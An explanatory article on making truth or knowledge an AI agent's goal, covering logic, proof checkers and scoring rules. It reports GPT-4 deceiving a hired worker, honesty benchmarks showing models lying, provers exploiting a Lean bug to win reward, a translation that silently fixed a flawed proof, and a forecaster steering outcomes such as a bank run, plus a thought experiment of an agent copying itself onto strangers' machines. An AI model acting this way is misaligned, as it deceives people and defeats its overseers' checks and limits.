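# Knowledge and Truth as Goals for Autonomous Software Agents

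## Software agents and the proposal to give them truth as a goal

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step. Such a program can trade shares, steer a robot or search the internet, and in principle it can copy itself to other computers and run there. Its designer has to choose the goal, and some proposals make it the discovery of truth, or the gathering and preservation of knowledge. These proposals range from theorems about idealised agents to remarks by Elon Musk about his AI company, xAI. They share a practical difficulty because the program needs a definition or measure of truth or knowledge that it can apply without asking a person.

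### Agents, objectives and utility functions

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, follow a standard textbook and define an agent as an entity that acts on its environment to reach goals, based on its beliefs about that environment. A program that books train journeys is a simple example, since it reads timetables, estimates delays and buys a ticket. A pocket calculator is not an agent in this sense, because it never compares actions by their outcomes.

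The objective is what the agent should bring about, in a form precise enough for the program to compare outcomes. "Get the passenger to Vienna before noon, and cheaply" is almost an objective, but "cheaply" leaves open how much a late arrival is worth in money. A utility function closes the gap by giving every outcome a number. Suppose that arriving before noon earns 100 points and each euro of the fare costs one. A 20-euro train arrives in time with probability 0.7, which makes its expected utility 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. A 40-euro train arrives in time with probability 0.95 and comes out at 55, so the agent buys the dearer ticket. In general it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

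EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent gives to an outcome if it takes the action, and U is the utility function. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, build their idealised agents on the same rule. Their utility function attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a whole history of actions and observations, and a second function sets how much each future moment counts.

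In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the numbers come from outside the agent, as a reward signal that follows its actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Alternatively, an agent can have a utility function from the start and compute its value from its own history. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of theoretical agents, describes these "utility agents" as fully autonomous because nobody has to supervise them with rewards.

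Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot whose designer wants it to explore and therefore rewards it for moving forward without hitting anything. The robot soon learns to turn in circles, which earns a perfect score without any exploration.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. The booking program needs a valid payment card, for example, though its objective doesn't mention one. Survival can also become an instrumental goal. Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable circumstances, a reward-driven agent that can write its own reward signal would act exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, because only an intact agent can keep collecting reward.

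Nearly every competent agent seeks knowledge as a means to its other goals. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, observes that any intelligent system with future goals has reason to find the regularities in its past observations, because they help it plan better. The proposals here make knowledge the final goal, which changes when the agent stops learning. The booking program has no reason to keep studying delays once nothing it could learn would change which ticket it buys, whereas an agent whose utility is knowledge has reason to continue as long as anything remains to be learned.

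### Who has proposed it, and why

The best-known theoretical agent in Laurent Orseau's field, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, maximises rewards in an unknown environment. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that such an agent is not fully autonomous, because a "teacher" must provide the rewards. He defined an agent that needs no teacher because its utility is what it learns about its world.

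In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010) points out that a baby who is neither hungry nor too hot still moves its fingers and watches what happens. He describes the programs that he and others had built since 1990 as "simple artificial scientists or artists", which reward themselves for improvements in their own model of the world. In his earlier paper, he also makes an engineering argument that a built-in drive to learn saves the agent a great deal of fruitless computation when outside rewards are rare. He acknowledges that this argument ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

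Musk's reason was moral, or rather a wish to stay out of moral disputes. When he presented xAI in July 2023 he gave its purpose as understanding the universe, and, as Fortune (2023) reported, he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build. He preferred this to programming morality directly, because then "you have to ask whose morality". (He also expected such an AI to find humanity too interesting to harm, which is a separate claim.)

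The three have little else in common, but each was drawn to an objective that can be stated in one sentence and seems neutral. Nobody has to list good deeds or resolve disagreements between cultures before the agent can start.

I think the simplicity is more real than the neutrality, though even Orseau's version keeps some of both.

In *AIXIjs*, knowledge is "an objective quantity" only once someone has chosen a model class (the hypotheses the agent considers) and a prior (the probabilities it starts with). Schmidhuber's measure is subjective by design, since what counts as progress depends on what the particular observer could already predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) objects that Musk is still deciding what the AI's goal should be, but indirectly and in a way he cannot reverse later.

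### Four aims under one name

"Truth as a goal" can mean at least four things: truthfulness (saying what is true), honesty (saying what one believes to be true), truth-seeking (acting to find out what is true), and preservation (keeping what one has found). A system can have any one of these without the others.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the first two into logical notation, together with a property they call being undeluded:

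- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. A system that is only honest can still be wrong, as when a weather program with a faulty sensor reports 30 degrees on a 20-degree day. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats honesty as a more attainable standard than truthfulness because an agent can always give the answer that its own model makes most probable, even when it does not know the correct one.

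Evans and colleagues add two difficult cases. In the first, a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that other staff know is false, so the company deceives the public although she does not. A program with many parts or many copies could deceive people in the same way. In the second, a system would gain from stating a falsehood but must stay honest, so it has an incentive to start believing the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion".

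The opposite failure, a system that has the facts and misstates them, is easy to produce. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 language models by asking about the same fact in two ways. They first gave the model a reason to state a falsehood. They then asked neutral questions, repeated to check for consistency, and took the answers as the model's belief. If the first answer contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation for Dutch government use, found a similar split among newer models, with GPT-5 scoring highest for factuality (0.76) and lowest for honesty (0.14). Across all the models in that evaluation, however, the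 two scores had a slight positive correlation, so it does not support the idea that knowledge makes a model dishonest.

Some critics reject the use of words such as "lie" and "believe" for AI systems. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), current AI systems cannot lie, because a lie requires knowledge of the truth and language models only recombine strings of text. Ren and colleagues avoid the philosophical question by treating belief as consistency of answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps "believes" in quotation marks but notes that researchers can sometimes find signs inside a model of what it assesses as true. The critics' objection is a bigger problem for honesty than for truthfulness, because honesty depends on belief, while even a thermometer, which believes nothing, can give a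 false reading. The objection also has little force against idealised agents like Orseau's, whose beliefs are the probabilities in their equations.

Truth-seeking concerns how an agent acts and does not require it to tell anyone the truth. Ren and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4, in which the model tried to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, by pretending to be visually impaired. A truth-seeking agent locked out of a database would have the same reason to lie, although GPT-4 was not seeking knowledge in this case. Conversely, a program that recites correct boiling points from a fixed table is truthful but does not seek truth.

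Preserving information is also a different goal from finding truth. A library that keeps a perfect copy of Ptolemy's astronomy preserves the false claim that the Sun circles the Earth. An agent that seeks truth might erase old records to make room for new measurements.

### The archive program

An imaginary archive program illustrates these distinctions. It searches the internet, breaks what it finds into single statements, keeps those it judges to be knowledge, and copies itself and its collection to other machines so that the collection survives. A successor is a copy or modified version of the program that carries on its goal. Marchal and colleagues describe a close counterpart, "Archivists", among the roles they expect future AI agents to take on. Archivists would classify and reorganise information and determine what stays accessible to later generations.

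The designer of an agent that has truth as a goal must first specify what counts as true. Some web pages give the height of Mount Everest as 8,848 metres and others as 8,849, and the agent needs a rule for choosing between them, or for recognising that both may be rounded reports of measurements. Logicians use the term truth predicate for a formula or procedure that holds of exactly the true sentences of a language. Evans and colleagues warn that any mechanism people can specify for judging truth will make errors. Refusing to judge would avoid those errors but give the agent no knowledge. They note that a system with no beliefs and no statements passes all three of their tests.

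The designer must also define knowledge. If the utility function only counts true statements, the agent can raise it most easily by writing out sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3 until the disks are full. A lucky guess on a web page may also be true, but most people would hesitate to call it knowledge.

It is also unclear what counts as preserved. A file can survive intact in a format that no one can read, or a successor can keep every statement but change the rule for admitting new ones. Schmidhuber advises that curious agents store everything they observe, arguing that the data are the only basis of all they can know. An archive that followed this advice would never discard a truth by mistake, but it would also keep every falsehood it collected from the internet.

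The last issue is what the program may do to reach its goal. Suppose it holds 1,000 true statements, its utility is the number that survive the year, and each machine fails within the year with probability 0.1, independently of the others. On one machine, it can expect 900 statements to survive. Spending its time reading to add 50 statements raises that figure to 945. Copying the collection to a second machine instead raises it to 990, so the program copies. A third machine raises it to 999, and each further machine adds a smaller gain that never reaches zero. The gain is the same whether the designer rents the machine or it belongs to a stranger. A designer who wants the program to stay off strangers' machines, or to stop at three copies, has to build that in.

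## What logic allows a program to say about truth

The archive program needs a rule for admitting statements. That rule could be a definition, which states what makes a statement true, or a test, which is a procedure that takes a statement and returns an answer. The definition of a prime number also works as a test, since a program can try all the possible divisors. "This program eventually stops" has a clear meaning too, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers such questions correctly for every program. People have also had tests without definitions, as when they read thermometers for two centuries before physicists could define temperature.

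Philosophers have mostly argued about how to define truth. According to the correspondence theory, a statement is true if the world is as the statement describes it. A program that followed this theory would compare "Everest is 8,849 metres high" with the mountain, or in practice with readings from instruments it has reason to trust. The coherence theory holds that a statement is true if it belongs to a consistent and comprehensive body of beliefs, so the program would check whether the statement contradicts what it already believes. This check is the easiest to automate, but a carefully consistent work of fiction would also pass it. Pragmatists tie truth to what works, or to what inquirers would eventually agree on, and their program would act on a statement and record whether the expected results followed. Deflationists hold that the word "true" adds nothing, because calling "snow is white"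 true is just claiming that snow is white. Their program would have no separate test for truth and would check the statement by examining snow.

### Tarski's undefinability theorem

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts one minimal requirement for a truth predicate. For every sentence S of the language,

True("S") if and only if S.

"7 is prime" is true if and only if 7 is prime, and so on for every other sentence. In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory able to express ordinary arithmetic can meet this requirement for its own language. (A theory here is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them.) The proof is short:

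1. Suppose that the language contains a formula True(x), and that the theory proves every instance of the schema.
2. Give each formula a number, so that arithmetic can refer to formulas. Let sub(n) be the number of the sentence that results from taking formula number n and putting the numeral n in place of its variable. Computing sub(n) is ordinary calculation, so arithmetic can express it.
3. The formula "not True(sub(x))" has a number of its own. Call it b. Put b in place of x and call the resulting sentence L, so that L is "not True(sub(b))".
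4. By the definition of sub, sub(b) is the number of L. The theory therefore proves: L if and only if not True("L"). In English, L amounts to "this sentence is not true".
5. The schema also has an instance for L: True("L") if and only if L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 give: True("L") if and only if not True("L"). This is a contradiction, so the theory was not consistent after all.

The theory must be consistent because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including all the instances of the schema, and so meets the requirement trivially. The construction in steps 2 and 3 also needs both addition and multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide whether each sentence of arithmetic with addition alone is true.

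The theorem limits what a language can express about itself. A richer language can still define truth for a weaker one, as set theory does for the sentences of arithmetic. Every sentence of arithmetic is still true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, but no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true ones. The archive program can file the height of Everest without difficulty. The limit becomes a problem if the program needs one truth predicate for everything it can express, including sentences such as "every statement in this archive is true".

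Incompleteness and undecidability also rest on similar constructions. To prove his incompleteness theorem of 1931, Kurt Gödel used "has a proof" where Tarski used "is true". Arithmetic can define "has a proof" because checking a proof is a calculation. The resulting sentence G is equivalent to "G has no proof", and no contradiction follows. If the theory is consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true but unprovable. Undecidability means that no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof, even though the property is easy to define. Löb's theorem, which belongs to the same family, restricts when a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable, and it becomes important when a program builds successors.

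| Property | Can arithmetic define it? | Can a program list every case? | Can a program decide every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text is a valid proof of S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S has a proof | Yes | Yes | No |
| S is true | No | No | No |

An archive of mathematics could therefore admit only statements that have been proved. If its axioms are true, it will never admit a falsehood, but it will miss some truths, and it will often be unable to determine whether an unproved statement has no proof or has one that is hard to find.

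### Ways round the theorem

Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no truth predicate, and each higher language has one that covers only the languages below it. The sentence L cannot arise, because no language has a truth predicate for its own sentences.

Adding even one truth predicate to a theory raises the question of how much it should contribute. *Axiomatic truth theories and reflection principles* (De Coster, 2021) compares two theories that add a truth predicate to arithmetic. TB adds the schema one sentence at a time and proves nothing new about numbers. CT adds general rules, such as that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, and it proves facts about numbers that arithmetic alone cannot. Critics use this against deflationists, arguing that if the word "true" adds nothing, it should not produce new mathematics. De Coster examines the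 reply that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its soundness, and that adding this commitment to TB gives systems as strong as CT. Neither theory gives the archive program a test it can run, since TB only reduces the question of whether "S" is true to the question of whether S.

The hierarchy is also awkward for a program that reads the internet. Suppose one web page claims that everything on a second page is false, and the second page makes the same claim about the first. Each page would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Saul Kripke raised this kind of difficulty in 1975 and proposed a single truth predicate that leaves some sentences without a value. Sentences receive their values in stages. At first no sentence counts as true or false. Then "snow is white" becomes true because snow is white, after which "'snow is white' is true" becomes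 true as well, and the process continues until another round changes nothing. L never receives a value, so it causes no contradiction. However, the language cannot express the fact that L has no value. If it had a word for "without a value", someone could write "this sentence is false or without a value", and the contradiction would return. *How to express selfreferential probability* extends Kripke's construction to agents that assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities.

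Probabilities allow a different escape. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered an agent that gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ) and whose language includes a symbol for that same probability, here written P("φ"). They required, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 must be certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and within every other such interval around 0.7. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7, which avoids the paradox.

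Take the sentence G that is equivalent to "P("G") < 1". If the agent gave G a probability of 0.8, the principle would make it certain that P("G") is below 0.9. It would then be certain of G, so its probability for G would be 1, not 0.8. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) = 1 and the agent is certain that P("G") is less than 1. This would be a contradiction if the agent had exact self-knowledge, but the principle only makes it certain that P("G") is above every rational number less than 1. It can therefore consistently believe that P("G") is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount. This belief is wrong, but by less than any positive fraction. Such a small error would be impossible if the only values were true and false.

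The four developed the result at a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The result is more limited than that word suggests. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that the proof shows suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. The proof also works for any consistent set of starting axioms, so one agent can be certain of an axiom and another certain of its denial while both satisfy the principle. The agent gains a way to describe its own beliefs almost perfectly, even if many of them are false.

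Logical induction is computable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from its prices.

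The market can price sentences of the form "digit number *k* of π is a 7", for values of *k* so large that no one has computed the digit. If it priced them all at 5 cents and a tenth turned out true, a trader could grow rich by buying every one. The prices must therefore move towards 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive other properties from the same condition, including that prices become accurate before proofs are available and that the reasoner comes to trust its own future reasoning. The market can also handle self-reference. The price of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents over time.

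*Logical Induction* (2016), which introduced the idea, presents it as a step towards agents that reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction. The known algorithm is far too slow to use. Even a fast one would not guarantee the accuracy of the archive program's estimates on any particular day. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its price stays between zero and one dollar forever.

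### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics nevertheless gives the program a better test than any other subject does. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements together with their proofs. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel provides certainty about the narrow claim that a given proof establishes a given formal statement.

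The claim is relative to the axioms. A Lean file can declare that P holds, and any later proof may then cite the declaration. Checking software by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 such cases in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems for testing automated provers. An archive program that may choose its own axioms could "prove" any statement. Forbidding new axioms prevents this but leaves some questions open. For example, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets.

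The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the "apply?" command could report success even though the kernel had not properly checked the result. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The Lean community has fixed the bug and released a stricter checker, but an archive program whose utility is the number of accepted theorems would have the same incentive to find and exploit other bugs.

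### Whether the formal statement matches the intended one

Problems with axioms and software bugs are fairly easy to catch. The translation from ordinary mathematical English into Lean is much harder to check, because the kernel checks only the Lean version.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Lean accepts three versions as well-formed statements. The faithful version adds the condition that the set contains at least one point. The second version omits this condition and is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. This false version is the word-for-word translation of the English. Mathematicians take the missing condition for granted, so a faithful translator has to add it. The third version swaps the order of "there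 is" and "for all", becoming "for every point y there is some point x at which the function is at least as large as at y". This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. The checker will therefore accept a proof of the third version as well as a proof of the faithful one.

Lean's conventions create further hazards. Every operation must return a value, so 2/0 equals 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such hazards on 13 versions of five widely used problem collections, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 warnings. Most of these mark places that deserve a second look, and the same problem can appear in several versions, but 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty. The researchers then corrected 20 provably defective problems. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved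 three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

Defects can also make a problem too easy. In 2025 Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

One remedy is to have a second program compare the two statements. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for this, it caught 91% of the known errors on a test set, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. People do better but still make mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an evaluation with 227 textbook statements, the majority of human judges accepted at least three translations that later checks in Lean showed to be unfaithful.

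A case from the spring of 2026 resembles the archive program. Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Every declaration had passed the kernel, and according to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users then inspected the library. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and he could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

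Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can solve this problem in general. They imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the least number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an *n* exists. Deciding whether it exists, for every equation of the relevant kind, is harder than Turing's halting problem. Lean will accept a translation even if no such *n* exists, because its function for "the least element" returns 0 when there is none. The result concerns the worst case, and human translators have no known way to overcome this limit either, but it means that the archive program cannot have a perfect test for faithfulness, even in mathematics.

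### When the proof itself changes in translation

A theorem can have a valid Lean proof even when the English argument it was meant to formalize is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked the model to write the same argument in Lean, but it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of the theorem, which made the flawed argument look verified.

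Translation can also hide mistakes in students' work. *FaithformBench* (2026) requires translations to be faithful even when the reasoning is invalid, so a translator should preserve a mistake and let the checker reject it. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students write proofs, experts judged translations unfaithful more often for incorrect steps (22 of 117), where a check is most useful, than for correct ones (18 of 1,038). In 12 cases, the software had silently repaired a small error because the step would not otherwise compile.

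OpenAI's announcement of September 2026 shows the problem in research. One of its models had produced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. A Lean version accompanied the paper, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two diverge. For instance, one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and uses a different infinite series. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has better support than the paper meant to explain it. Even if the paper is correct, it is hard to learn from, which matters for an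 archive meant to preserve understanding as well as results. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, told New Scientist that he had looked through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven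 relevant and only one formally verified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) repeated his remarks.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised fourteen others. OpenAI said an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version.

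An archive program that admitted only checked results would have left out more than half of the main results, though most of those left out were probably sound. If it had admitted everything on the first day, it would have stored three invalid arguments and needed a record of which results depended on which to remove them. Even for the checked results, it could confirm only the Lean statement, not the accompanying English paper.

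## Settling facts about the world by scores, votes and results

Most of the statements that the archive program collects, such as claims about the height of Everest or whether it will rain in Vienna tomorrow, cannot be proved from axioms as a theorem can in Lean. For these claims the program needs a proxy for truth. It could score forecasts against what later happened, pay people to vote on the answer, or act on a claim and see whether the action succeeds.

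### Scoring forecasts

Suppose a weather program believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and its designer wants it to report exactly that. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, charges the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. If the program reports *r*, its expected cost is

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)².

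Reporting 0.7 therefore gives an average penalty of 0.21, and every other report gives a higher one. Reporting 1, for example, gives 0.30. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the average penalty for a report of *r* would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*, and the program would do best to claim that rain was certain.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write S(*p*, *q*) for the average score of a forecast *p* when outcomes follow the probabilities *q*. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for all *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if every *p* other than *q* scores strictly less. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, and the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome are both strictly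 proper.

Such a rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest, and over many forecasts it also favours the better informed. If it rains on 70% of days, a program that forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day receives an average penalty of 0.21 a day, while one that always forecasts the next day's weather correctly and with certainty receives none. But somebody else has to choose the questions, because a program that chose its own could avoid any penalty by forecasting sunrise every morning. Something outside the program also has to record the outcomes.

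The program cannot replace that record by examining its own beliefs. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, uses a theorem of the statistician Philip Dawid to distinguish being well calibrated from being certain of it. A machine with coherent probabilities is certain that its forecasts will prove well calibrated, whatever the weather does. Kim also proves, under some basic assumptions, that a machine can learn the true probabilities only if it can observe them directly, roughly by counting frequencies in the whole population.

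Developers train language models on the logarithmic score, but they apply it to the next word of a text, not to facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this produces falsehoods even if the training text contains none. A model that has never seen a certain person's birthday cannot work it out from a pattern, so it spreads its probability over many dates and is usually wrong when it has to give one. For arbitrary facts of this kind, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model will get at least about a fifth of its answers about birthdays wrong. The result covers models after this first stage of training, before developers do anything to make them more reliable.

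### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being correct therefore earns *p* points on average, while an abstention earns zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

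The remedy is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A designer who wants answers only above a confidence *t* sets *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t* and solves for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.)

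Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how much the grading method matters. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of 2025 and tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct answers from 71% to 61%, so the more careful version looks worse on a conventional leaderboard. But under scoring that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of the questions to 9%. The other three models followed the same pattern.

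The researchers then stated the grading scheme in each question so that the models could adjust to it. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double check and would have done better never answering.

The archive program could use the same formula to decide which statements to admit. With a penalty of 9, it would store only statements it rated more than 90% likely to be true. But a designer would have to choose the penalty. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and the designer would have to make such comparisons for everything on the internet. The threshold also applies to the program's own confidence, so a program as overconfident as those four models would fill its archive with errors even if it followed the rule exactly.

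### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cannot affect the event, but an agent that acts in the world often can. If the archive program gives a website a 70% chance of going offline this week, its expected penalty is 0.21. It could instead forecast 100%, flood the site with requests until it fails, and receive no penalty.

Merely publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it judges likely to default, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another. If every driver avoids the road whenever the forecast puts the chance of a jam above 50%, and they all take it otherwise, no forecast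 can be right.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers filled in, the probability of heads is 0.6 plus one fifth of the reported probability. The Brier score then works out as follows:

| Reported probability of heads | Actual probability after the report | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
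| 0.83 | 0.766 | 0.183 |

Only the report of 0.75 is honest, because it is the only one that matches what the forecaster believes after making it. But a report of 0.83 receives the lowest penalty. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the penalty by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

The exaggeration does little harm here, but Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumed formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. But the AI gets its best expected Brier score by reporting that a run is certain. That report leads to a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate 10% forecast, which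 leaves the bank fairly safe. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore publish that a run is certain and very likely bring the bank down, even without any aim of harming it.

Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the best-scoring report almost never equals the forecaster's belief, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. For questions with two possible outcomes, a designer can make the gap between report and belief as small as desired, but only with rules that might pay millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the gap averaged 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to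 manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that also allows for audits of the expert.

Another approach is to change how the program learns. It can treat the latest outcomes as fixed, fit its forecast to them, publish, and repeat, instead of searching for the report with the best score. In the coin example, a first forecast of 0.70 leads to 0.74, then 0.748, and eventually 0.75, the honest forecast. With the bank, the process also ends at an accurate forecast, but a program that starts below 60% ends at 10% and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The bank's fate then depends on an arbitrary starting point rather than on the AI's choice of whichever outcome improves its score.

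Measuring accuracy afterwards will not reveal the problem either. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can actively shape the data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes predicting well by learning about people from predicting well by steering them, but the Brier score treats both the same.

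### Paying voters to agree

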